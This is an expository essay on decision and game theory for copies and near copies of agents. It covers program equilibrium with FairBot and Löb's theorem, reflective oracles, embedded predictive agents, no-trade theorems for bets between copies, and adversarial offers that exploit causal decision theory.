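Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, place no restriction on the players' beliefs. Their players repeat a game like matching pennies forever for prizes such as ice cream and milk shakes, and neither knows exactly how much the other likes them. Each player's tastes are drawn at random once, from a narrow range and independently of the other's. The players are perfectly rational, may discount the future at whatever rate, and learn about each other only from past moves.

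The argument is simplest for players who think only about the current round. If both make a definite move, at least one forecast must be badly wrong, for the same reason as before. So if both forecast well, at least one player must be randomising. But a rational player randomises only if both moves are worth exactly the same to it. If B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127, for example, B's tastes must satisfy one exact equation for that to be true. At any point there are only finitely many possible histories, so B could have reached only finitely many forecasts, each with its own equation. B's tastes can take any value in a continuous range, so the chance that they satisfy one of these equations is zero.

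Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead. For almost all tastes, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of its forecasts does not go to zero. According to the published abstract, the forecasts differ substantially from the true probabilities "a positive fraction of the time". An outside observer may still see regularities, such as how often each player chooses heads over the long run.

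This theorem does not cover copies that know they are copies. It assumes that the players' tastes are independent, whereas a copy can find out its opponent's tastes by looking at its own.

### Programs that read each other's code

Copies that can read each other's code may not need to simulate each other or learn. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which two players each submit a program that can read the other's code, and neither player could do better by submitting a different program. In a prisoner's dilemma, one such equilibrium consists of two copies of a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each program only has to compare two texts, which avoids an endless regress of programs simulating each other.

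Such cooperation breaks down easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a copy whose code has one extra comment. The original will defect against this copy, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs to avoid this. Its program FairBot searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, because each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

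The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system of axioms proves "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then it also proves P. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof runs as follows:

1. If there is a proof of A, then B is true, because the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate. In the same way, if there is a proof of B, then A is true.
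2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each. So if there is a proof of "A and B", then "A and B" is true.
3. The axioms of arithmetic are strong enough to prove step 2. By Löb's theorem, they therefore also prove "A and B".

Both searches succeed, so both FairBots cooperate. Each has proved what the other will do without running it. This outcome depends on their searching for proofs of cooperation. If two programs instead cooperated by default and defected only on finding a proof that the other would defect, the same reasoning shows that both would defect.

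The proof doesn't depend on the two programs being identical. FairBots cooperate even if different programmers wrote them in different languages or, within limits, if they search for proofs in different formal systems. As long as arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

One weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. Before cooperating, Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates. In practice a program can only search for proofs up to some length, but the argument still works if the limit is high enough.

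Proof doesn't help an agent that wants to act differently from its exact copy. Suppose a program cooperates if it can prove in arithmetic that its copy will defect, and otherwise defects. If such a proof existed, both the program and its copy would find it and cooperate. Their cooperation would also be provable in arithmetic, contradicting the first proof. So if arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists and both programs defect, though neither can prove that the other will. An outsider who takes the consistency of arithmetic as an extra axiom can follow this reasoning and predict both choices.

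### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

Fallenstein and colleagues found another way to avoid the diagonal argument. They imagine a device, called a reflective oracle, that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than p?" The machine may itself consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

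A machine can query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would answer yes and the machine would always output 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would answer no and the machine would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 1/2, and the oracle answers yes half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

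CDT agents that use a reflective oracle to choose their best act always play a Nash equilibrium, so they defect in a prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies, each correctly foresees that the other will show heads with probability 1/2, but neither can foresee which side the other will show. Separate questions to the oracle get independent random answers, even if the wording is the same. Two agents with identical programs can therefore choose differently, so they count as near copies here.

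### Agents that predict their own acts

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment and revises them based on what it observes. Their "embedded" agent has hypotheses about the whole universe, including itself. It predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and it treats each action as evidence about which universe it is in.

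This makes a difference for the twins from the previous section, which either both cooperate 90% of the time or both cooperate 10% of the time. An embedded agent that gives each of these two universes a 50% probability expects its twin to match its choice 82% of the time, so it cooperates if the payoffs are the same as before. An ordinary agent would give its twin a 50% chance of cooperating whatever it chose itself, so it would defect.

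Meulemans and colleagues measure how closely an agent's beliefs link it to its surroundings. They divide the probability of a universe by the product of the separate probabilities of its agent and environment, then take the logarithm. In this example, the result is log₂(0.5/0.25), or one bit. If the measure is zero for every universe, an embedded agent that plans optimally behaves just like an ordinary one.

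Meulemans and colleagues chose EDT for this agent partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and partly because EDT makes cooperation possible. Their agents' cooperation is therefore not independent evidence that EDT is right. They did not use FDT because they considered it hard to formalise in their setting.

Their agent, like any EDT agent, must also give every act some positive probability, so it can become more and more confident about its next choice but never certain before making it.

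#### Beliefs that leave out the agent itself

The agent's forecasts become accurate if its beliefs contain a grain of truth, which here means that it initially assigns a positive probability to the true universe, including the agent itself. Its total prediction error over all time is at most −log of that probability. For example, if the initial probability is one in a thousand, the limit is about ten bits.

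The twins show how easily an agent can fail to meet this condition. Suppose they play repeatedly and each looks only one round ahead. In the first round, both cooperate. Each now gives the cooperative universe a probability of almost 99%, so its own next choice adds little evidence. It expects its twin to cooperate with probability 0.82 even if it defects, so it defects and expects to earn 1.64. The twin reasons the same way, so both defect and earn nothing. The evidence from the two rounds cancels out, so both agents return to a probability of 1/2 for that universe and cooperate again. They alternate forever without noticing, because neither universe they consider contains an agent that alternates.

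Adding an alternating agent to the list would not solve the problem, because it would change the beliefs of the agent using the list, and possibly its best choice. The list has to include the agents that choose on the basis of that same list. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known ideal agent, does not meet this requirement. Its list contains every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so it gives no probability to an environment that contains another AIXI.

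Reflective oracles had already solved this problem for ordinary agents, and Meulemans and colleagues extend the solution to embedded ones. They also construct an alternative, a universal predictor that can forecast universes whose agents rely on the same predictor, and prove that it exists. Nachbar's theorem implies that the strategies available to agents with a reflective oracle cannot form a neutral set. The condition they fail to meet is probably the one about non-random strategies, because these agents break ties at random and a version that broke them in some fixed way might not be in the set.

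#### Embedded equilibria

If embedded agents in a repeated game have beliefs that contain a grain of truth, they come arbitrarily close to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are linked to those of others, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. Further conditions must hold for the agents to approach an embedded equilibrium, in which their choices are best given the true similarities between them.

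Unlike a Nash equilibrium, either kind can include cooperation between twins in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But the subjective version is fairly weak, because agents that always cooperate never see what would happen if they defected. A false belief that the other would defect too could keep them cooperating indefinitely.

#### Why simple worlds contain similar agents

The agent needs some reason to expect a link with others. Meulemans and colleagues derive one from Occam's razor. They give each universe a prior probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Suppose it takes m bits to describe the surroundings and k bits to describe an agent. A universe with two unrelated agents takes about m + 2k bits. If the second agent is a copy, the program needs only m + k bits, plus a few for the instruction to run the agent again. If k = 1,000,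 the universe with the copy is nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as any particular universe with an unrelated second agent.

There are also about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible agents of that length, so the unrelated ones may together be at least as probable as the copy. The agent therefore need not expect to meet copies everywhere. Meulemans and colleagues prove only that, under this prior, the agent and its environment always carry some information about each other.

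An agent that allows for similarity between itself and others can, if they really are similar, forecast how they will act in situations that neither it nor they have met before. In the twins example, this lowers the upper limit on its total error from two bits to one, though its actual error may not fall. But averaged over universes according to the agent's own prior, allowing for similarity never makes the forecasts worse.

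### What no computer can do

These ideal agents can learn to predict any computable universe, including every computable opponent. No computable agent can do this, because another program can run its forecasting rule and always do the opposite, which keeps the forecasts wrong by at least 1/2 forever. An opponent that tried this against a reflective oracle would end up choosing at random.

Some reflective oracles are "limit computable", meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. But the program can't detect when this has happened, so the guesses are of little use to an agent with a deadline. AIXI is not even limit computable, although versions that come close to its performance are. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) adds that the assumption that all players use the same oracle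 is hard to justify. Copies of one program would at least share any approximation to an oracle they contain, but that approximation is itself a program, so the diagonal argument applies to it again.

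## The logic of betting against a copy, or on what a copy will do

Two exact copies know that they will choose the same thing, even if neither can foresee what it will be. That is usually enough to work out the result of a bet between them in advance.

Suppose each copy writes down a whole number from 1 to 10, and whoever writes the higher number collects $10 from the other. They will write the same number, so neither pays anything. The same happens in every symmetric bet, in which both players have the same options and payoffs and one player's gain is the other's loss. Let u(x, y) be the amount a player receives for choosing x when the other chooses y. The other player receives u(y, x), and the two amounts must add up to zero, so u(x, y) = −u(y, x). If both choose x, then u(x, x) = −u(x, x), which is true only if u(x, x) is zero. If there is a fee to take part, each copy loses the fee.

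Near copies can win or lose a particular round, but neither has an advantage. Suppose two runs of a program play rock-paper-scissors, and each independently plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with probability 0.3 and scissors with probability 0.2. The first run is as likely to win with rock against scissors as to lose with scissors against rock, and the same is true of the other winning combinations. Its average gain is therefore zero, as it would be for any probabilities the two runs shared.

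An EDT or FDT agent that knows it faces an exact copy will therefore refuse to pay a fee to play. A CDT agent might pay. If it expects its copy to play rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time, it expects to gain an average of 25 cents by playing paper in a game for $1, so a 10-cent fee looks worthwhile. Its copy reasons the same way, so both play paper, tie, and lose their fees. This depends on a poor forecast, though, because an agent that notices it is leaning towards paper can infer that its copy is too.

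### Taking sides on an outside event

A bet on an outside event, such as rain tomorrow, is asymmetric because it has a buyer and a seller. Exact copies have the same evidence and assess it in the same way, so they give rain the same probability. Suppose this is 70%, and each copy may take either side of a contract that pays $1 if it rains. At 60 cents both want to buy, and at 80 cents both want to sell, so at either price nobody takes the other side.

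A broker could offer one copy only the buyer's side of the bet and the other only the seller's. The buyer would pay at most 70 cents and the seller would accept no less, so they could trade only at 70 cents, where neither expects to gain. A one-cent fee would rule out that trade. Both copies could benefit if their circumstances differed, for example if rain would ruin one's business and help the other's, but strangers could insure each other just as well.

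Assigning roles does not help a program profit from playing against its copy either. If exact copies play matching pennies without knowing their roles, their coins always match, so the player assigned to win on a match always wins. If they know their roles, they are only near copies, and the program may win consistently in one role, but it then loses just as consistently in the other. If a fair coin toss assigns the roles, the program gains nothing on average.

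### Two games that differ by a label

Copies can do better if a third party puts up the money. Suppose two exact copies each pick heads or tails, and each receives $1 if they pick the same side. They can pick heads for an arbitrary reason, such as alphabetical order, and be sure of winning. If each instead receives $1 only when they pick different sides, they are sure to fail, however clever they are.

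Yet the games differ only in a label. Swapping the names of the sides for one player, so that its "heads" counts as tails, turns the second game into the first. This makes no difference to two strangers who each toss a fair coin, since they win half the time in both games. It does matter for copies, because they see the same labels and make the same choice. Superrational reasoning therefore gives different results in two games that game theorists would normally treat as the same, since they assume that renaming the options makes no difference.

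Talking to each other does not help exact copies choose differently, because each can work out what it would say and will hear exactly that from the other. They need some difference between them. If each copy can see whether it is player 1 or player 2, the program can assign a side to each number, as with the twins' numbered rooms. An outside signal also works if it shows the copies different things, as a traffic light shows green to one road and red to the other.

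Computer scientists have studied the same problem in networks of identical processors. It is often useful for one processor to act as leader. If each has its own number, they can choose the one with the highest. Kranakis surveys "anonymous" networks, whose processors are as alike as possible. In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that for a wide class of symmetrical networks, no deterministic program can elect a leader.

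The proof is simple for a ring of processors working in step. They all start in the same state. Whenever their states match, they send and receive the same messages, and so move to the same next state. If one declares itself leader, the others do too, so the ring can't choose a single leader. A less symmetrical layout can solve the problem. In a row of three, for instance, the middle processor can become leader because it is the only one with two neighbours.

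Random draws also solve it. Each of two processors draws a random n-bit number and sends it to the other. The one with the higher number leads, and if the numbers are equal they draw again. A tie has probability 1/2ⁿ, so with ten bits it happens about once in a thousand tries. Copies can use the same method in the second coin game, with the higher number meaning heads and the lower meaning tails. But the draws must be independent, or exact copies will tie every time.

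Being able to choose differently does not give copies a reason to bet against each other. Each copy can toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell a contract on rain, but they still agree about how likely rain is. They would need different information to disagree.

### Why different information is not enough

Suppose one copy has seen a weather report and the other hasn't. They may give rain different probabilities, and a bet at a price between the two would seem to suit both. But such disagreements are hard to sustain. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their present probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on.

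For example, suppose two people think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they tell each other these figures, each can infer the other's result, and both move to 1/2. If each made several tosses and neither knows how many the other made, they may have to keep exchanging revised figures until they agree.

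Two copies can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann, someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and two copies estimate the probability that it is the 1 or the 4. The first copy learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). The second learns only whether it is the 4. If the card is the 1, the first copy's probability is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's figure. But the figures are not common knowledge, because the second copy can't rule out the 3, and if the card were the 3, the first copy wouldn't know whether the second's figure was 1/3 or 1.

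Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the card is a 1 or a 4 costs 40 cents. These copies would not trade it, although the first appears to gain by buying and the second by selling. If the card were high, a careful first copy would refuse to buy, because the second would sell only if it knew that the card was not the 4, and the contract would then be worthless. So if the first copy is willing to buy, the second can infer that the card is low. The second then raises its probability that the contract will pay to 1/2 and refuses to sell.

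Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information trade and common knowledge*, proved that this happens quite generally. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

- The traders have no reason to trade before they receive their private information, so nobody wants insurance.
- None of them likes risk for its own sake.
- They agree about what each possible piece of information would mean.
- When a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that everyone involved finds it acceptable.

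Under these assumptions, nobody expects to gain by trading on private information, and traders who dislike risk do not trade at all. The economist Milton Harris called this result the Groucho Marx theorem, after Groucho's joke about refusing to join any club that would have him as a member.

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a bet between two traders and a hidden signal that has five possible values. The first trader wins $1 from the second if event 1 happens and loses $1 if event 2 happens. The table gives the probability of each combination of event and signal value.

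| Signal | Event 1 | Event 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The first trader cannot tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. The second cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. If the signal is 3, the first trader knows it is 3 or 4 and gives event 1 a probability of 2/3. The second knows it is 2 or 3 and gives event 2 a probability of 2/3. Naive traders would both accept, each expecting to gain about 33 cents. More careful traders would reason as follows:

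1. The second trader would recognise signal 1 and refuse. So if the first trader sees "1 or 2" and the second accepts, the signal must be 2, which favours the second. The first trader should therefore refuse on seeing "1 or 2".
2. The first trader would recognise signal 5 and refuse. So if the second trader sees "4 or 5" and the first accepts, the signal must be 4, which favours the first. The second trader should therefore refuse on seeing "4 or 5".
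3. The first trader, who sees "3 or 4", now knows that the second will accept only if the signal is 3. The two events are then equally likely, so the bet is worth nothing, and even a slight dislike of risk is a reason to decline. The second trader reaches the same conclusion.

Copies fit these theorems better than people do. Aumann notes that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly, perhaps because they suspect each other of systematic errors or started with different probabilities. Two copies of a program start with the same probabilities and interpret evidence in the same way, and each can assume that it shares any bias the other has. If the only difference is that one copy has had more time to think, its willingness to bet still gives the other a reason to be wary.

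Naive copies would bet with each other, but the program would make no money from it. In Milgrom and Stokey's example, naive traders would accept the bet at signals 2, 3 and 4. The second trader's advantage at signal 2 cancels the first trader's at signal 4, and neither has an advantage at signal 3, so each trader's average gain is zero.

### A market on a copy's choice

To profit from knowing its own procedure, a copy needs to bet with someone who doesn't know that procedure, or who doesn't ask why the copy wants to bet. Such people may not be rare. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, which is one sign that outsiders misjudge what others will do.

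In this hypothetical example, two exact copies each choose X or Y. Each copy cares only about its own money and gets $20 more from Y than from X. Outsiders sell two kinds of contract. The first costs 30 cents and pays $1 if the other copy picks X. The second costs 70 cents and pays $1 if the other copy picks Y. Each copy may buy up to 100 contracts, all of one kind. The table shows how much money a copy ends up with, counting X itself as worth nothing.

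| Own choice and contracts | Other copy picks X | Other copy picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| X, with 100 contracts on X | $70 | −$30 |
| Y, with 100 contracts on X | $90 | −$10 |
| X, with 100 contracts on Y | −$70 | $30 |
| Y, with 100 contracts on Y | −$50 | $50 |

An EDT agent expects the other copy to match it. It compares $70 in the first row with −$10, −$70 and $50 in the rows below, so it picks X, buys contracts on X and makes $70. An FDT agent does the same. A CDT agent notices that Y pays $20 more than X whatever contracts it holds and whatever the other copy does. It picks Y, expects the other copy to do the same, buys contracts on Y and makes $50.

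A defender of CDT will say that the evidential copies each gave up $20, since their contracts would have paid out anyway. Once both copies hold contracts on X, they face the twins' prisoner's dilemma again, where choosing X is cooperating and choosing Y is defecting.

If the contracts instead pay on the holder's own choice, picking X causes the contracts on X to pay, so a CDT agent picks X and makes $70. This makes the causal copies' behaviour look stranger, because a CDT agent treats a contract on its own choice differently from one on its copy's choice, even though the two always pay the same amount when the copies are exact.

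With near copies, the evidential strategy works only if the copies' choices are fairly strongly correlated. Suppose the other copy matches the agent's choice with probability q, whichever option the agent picks. Picking X and betting on X is then worth 100q − 30 dollars, while picking Y and betting on X is worth 90 − 100q. The first is worth more only if q is above 0.6, and in that case it also beats the other possibilities. Lewis's formula for the twins gives the same threshold, because the ratio of the $20 prize to the $100 prize is 0.2 and (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6.

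The choice also depends on the size of the bet. If exact copies may buy at most N contracts each, an evidential copy makes 0.7N dollars from X and 20 + 0.3N dollars from Y, so it picks X only if N is more than 50. With a smaller limit, it picks Y and bets on Y, as a causal copy does.

#### What happens when the market catches on

Both kinds of copy profit at first because outsiders do not know which procedure the copies follow. Once outsiders learn that the causal copies always pick Y, their bids will raise the price of a contract on Y to nearly $1. The copies will still get their $20 from Y, but nothing from the market.

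Contracts on what evidential copies will do are harder to price. Let c be the price in dollars of a contract on X, and 1 − c the price of one on Y. With 100 contracts, a copy that picks X and bets on it makes 100 − 100c dollars, while one that picks Y and bets on it makes 20 + 100c. The copies therefore pick X if c is below 0.40 and Y if it is above. If outsiders see that the copies will pick X and raise the price past 40 cents, the copies switch to Y. At exactly 40 cents, each copy makes $60 either way, so that price doesn't determine their choice either.

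So if the copies see the prices before they choose, outsiders can know the procedure perfectly and still lose. They can avoid this by not selling the two contracts for a combined price of $1. If they charge at least 80 cents for X and $1 for Y, the copies can't make more than the $20 they get from picking Y without buying any contracts. Outsiders could also require the copies to choose first, in secret, and let the price adjust before anyone trades. A copy that had chosen X would then find contracts on X selling for close to $1.

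*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that full information about a free agent and its situation may not always make its choice predictable, even if the agent uses no randomness. The market on evidential copies gives this claim limited support. Anyone who knows the procedure can predict the choice at any given price, but no price can be an accurate forecast, because the copies respond to it.

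### The dispute over odds on one's own act

Because an exact copy's choice matches the agent's own, a bet on the copy resembles a bet on oneself. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can sensibly assign odds to its own next choice. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that it can't while it is still deliberating, a view Levi expressed as "deliberation crowds out prediction."

Everyone in this dispute accepts that other people can have such odds. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) distinguishes two points of view in Newcomb's problem. An outside observer relies on objective information, such as how often past predictions were right, while the person choosing may also know private facts, such as an initial inclination to take one box.

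#### Two arguments from betting

Spohn's 1977 argument starts from the idea that a person's probabilities show in the bets they will accept. Whether to accept an ordinary bet depends on the ratio of price to stake. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, uses an example to explain why a bet on one's own act is different. In it, someone slightly prefers B to A but would switch to A for a gain of more than 4. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 brings a gain of 5, so this person should take the bet and do A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio but brings a gain of only 2, so they should refuse it. No ratio separates good bets on A from bad ones, so on Spohn's view the person has no probability for doing A.

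Levi's argument begins with someone who prefers a to b and can bet on choosing a. If the bet pays $10, this person can buy it for any price up to $10, choose a and be sure not to lose money. The highest acceptable price equals the payout, so the betting rate is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the person must already be certain of choosing a. But Levi holds that someone certain not to do b no longer has b as an option, so principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

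Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do two things together does not mean being willing to do either one alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but will not accelerate if they have any doubt about changing lanes. Similarly, someone unsure whether they will do *a* should not pay $10 for a bet that returns at most $10. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that a person who controls both the bet and the act cannot have such doubt. A person who doesn't control the act can assign it ordinary odds, but then they are not deliberating about it.

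Levi has the stronger case in this exchange, but it still depends on equating betting rates with probabilities, as Levi acknowledges. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects that step. Hájek is very confident of falling asleep tonight, but would be much less confident after placing a bet that paid a million dollars for doing so. The bet changes the probability it is supposed to measure. *The puzzle of the hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2009) describes a group of rational players who trust one another and act in their common interest, and whose betting rates also differ from their probabilities.

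Rabinowicz describes a bet that would avoid the problem, at least in theory. The agent agrees to a price and a stake, and the other party then decides whether the agent must buy or sell. If the agent has no idea which it will be, the deal gives it no extra reason to do or avoid the act. Suppose its probability for the act is 0.7 and the stake is $100. At a price of $60, it would expect to gain $10 by buying or lose $10 by selling. A cautious agent that judges the deal by the worse of the two accepts only at $70, so the price reveals its probability. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely know so little about what the other party will want.

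#### Whether such odds would be any use

Spohn also argued that an agent has no use for probabilities of its own acts when deciding, because it simply chooses the act it likes best. Rabinowicz answers that these probabilities can save effort, since an agent need not spend long on an unattractive option that it is unlikely to take. They also matter when the agent's leaning toward an act is evidence about the situation, as in Skyrms's model of deliberation.

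Joyce (2002), in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, grants that an agent's beliefs about its own decision do not justify an act, but argues that they help to cause it and so tend to come true. For Hájek, Levi's ban on holding such beliefs while deliberating is also hard to reconcile with the usual rules for revising beliefs. Someone may reasonably think on Monday that they have a 50% chance of ordering red wine on Friday. Starting to deliberate on Friday gives them no evidence against that figure, yet Levi would have them give it up.

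These replies show that the betting arguments do not rule out assigning probabilities to one's own acts. But Spohn and Levi are right that ordinary betting odds are a poor way to measure these probabilities.

### Whether odds on a copy escape the dispute

At first sight, odds on a copy's act seem harmless, because the copy is someone else. But if an agent may not have a probability for its own act A, it may not have one for any event E that its act is evidence about. Otherwise it could work backwards, using a formula that Rabinowicz gives:

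P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

Let E be the event that the copy does A. For an exact copy, P(E | A) is 1 and P(E | not A) is 0, so P(A) equals P(E). For a near copy that matches the agent 82% of the time whichever act the agent chooses, the two conditional probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18. If the agent thinks the near copy has a 66% chance of doing A, the agent's own chance of doing A must be (0.66 − 0.18)/(0.82 − 0.18), or 75%. This calculation fails only if the two conditional probabilities are equal, as they are for an unrelated stranger.

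Hájek uses twins to make the same point against the ban. If I am not allowed to assign a probability to my own choice, and I believe that my twin will choose as I do, then I am not allowed to assign one to his choice either. An agent that doesn't know which of two copies it is would have to give up probabilities for both copies' choices. Levi and Spohn can accept these consequences, but the ban then covers much more than it first appears to.

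Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that a deliberating agent's beliefs about its acts are so closely tied to what causes them that the agent can create new evidence, which outweighs earlier correlations between its acts and the state of the world. This may be plausible for a predictor working from old data, but it is less plausible for an exact copy, because the copy creates the same evidence about itself at the same time.

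Even if Levi and Spohn are right, evidential copies can trade in the constructed market. They compare whole packages, such as "pick X and bet on X", so they need only the probability that the other copy picks X given that they pick X themselves. Levi accepts conditional probabilities of this kind. Causal copies have more difficulty because, to value a contract, they need an unconditional probability for the other copy's choice. In this case they can avoid the problem by deciding on Y before they bet, since Y is better whatever the other copy does.

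Spohn's observation about bets on one's own act also applies to evidential copies. Betting on the other copy gave them a reason to change their own choice. They switched from Y to X because the total gain from 100 contracts was large enough, and at the same odds they would have stayed with Y if the limit had been 40. Causal copies get no such reason from the bet, so for them the odds work more like odds on the weather.

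A third run of the program could bet while the other two choose. If the choosers neither know about the bet nor receive any of the winnings, the bet gives them no new motive, and the bettor can treat their choice as an ordinary event. The bettor still has to work out what they will choose, but if they don't need to predict the bettor, it avoids the endless regress of copies simulating each other. If the choosers know about the bet and share the winnings, evidential copies again have a reason to let the prices influence their choice.

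## Offers by which outsiders take money from predictable agents

In the market on a copy's choice, outsiders lost money because they did not know which procedure the copies followed. An outsider who does know an agent's procedure can design an offer that the agent will accept and lose money on. The best-known offers of this kind work against CDT agents, but some work against EDT agents too.

### Two boxes and a seller who predicts

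In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a seller sells two closed boxes for $1 each. A buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected him to leave. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer cares only about his average winnings, and he has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

The box he buys contains $3 only if she predicted wrongly, which has probability 0.25. Buying therefore loses him $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), so an EDT agent buys nothing.

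A CDT agent instead uses its present probabilities for what the seller predicted: p₁ for box 1, p₂ for box 2 and p₀ for no purchase. Box 1 contains money if she predicted box 2 or no purchase, which has probability p₀ + p₂. Box 2 contains money with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Buying that box looks worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to the CDT agent, so the agent buys it.

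Once he has paid and knows which box he chose, he agrees with the seller that it has a 75% chance of being empty, and he would no longer pay a dollar for it. He could foresee this regret, but the ordinary version of CDT does not take it into account.

The seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. A CDT agent always buys a box, so she would be right half the time if she guessed. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can profit by putting any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the box she expects him to leave. For example, if she is 55% accurate and puts $2.10 in the box, he expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. Many people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

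If the buyer is a deterministic program whose code the seller has, the buyer is certain to lose money. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that an outside predictor could fill the boxes and give them to the seller closed. The seller would then know no more than the buyer, as a genuine Dutch book requires.

### Paying to avoid one's own choice

The seller can also make the loss certain without predicting perfectly. Suppose she predicts the buyer's choice on Sunday and will offer him the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. He could decline to pay, then buy no box on Tuesday, and lose nothing.

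A CDT agent knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday. He predicts the result of that purchase as an outside observer would, and expects to lose $0.25. He therefore pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid it. An EDT agent would also pay if he knew he was going to follow CDT on Tuesday, so the problem lies in Tuesday's choice, not in Monday's reasoning.

CDT agents also change their minds in Newcomb's problem, where they would pay beforehand to commit themselves to taking one box. A defender can explain this by saying that a commitment could affect the prediction before the predictor examines the agents, but not afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday.

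One possible repair is for the agent to follow on Tuesday whatever plan CDT would have favoured on Monday. This agent refuses to pay the $0.20, because buying nothing is a better plan. But on Monday, buying a box already looks at least $0.50 better than buying nothing. The agent therefore buys one and loses $0.25 on average, instead of a certain $0.20.

The repair can also let a trivial choice change a later, important one. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If it follows the plan it would have favoured at its first decision, it takes one box. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision would have come after the scan, and it would have taken both boxes.

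### A copy in place of the predictor

The Adversarial Offer can be adapted to use a copy of the agent instead of a predictor. The agent and its copy are in separate rooms, and each is offered boxes 1 and 2 at $1 each. A buyer's box contains $3 if the other buyer does not buy the box with the same number. Neither buyer can affect what the other does.

If both agents always buy and choose the same number with probability q, each finds money with probability 1 − q. Each then makes 3(1 − q) − 1 = 2 − 3q dollars on average, which is a loss if q is above 2/3. At q = 0.75 the average loss is 25 cents, as in the original offer. Exact copies always choose the same number, so each loses the full dollar. A CDT agent buys anyway, because the earlier calculation still applies if p₀, p₁ and p₂ describe the other buyer's choice.

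The seller needs to know only that the copies usually choose the same box, not which box they will choose. She gains $2 when they match and loses $4 when they differ, so if they match with probability q, she gains an average of 6q − 4 dollars per pair.

Strangers with similar habits can lose in the same way. If two strangers each pick box 1 nine times in ten, they agree 82% of the time and each lose 46 cents on average. But a stranger who learns of the other's habit can switch to box 2 and make $1.70 on average. An exact copy can't avoid the loss this way, because the other copy learns the same thing and switches too.

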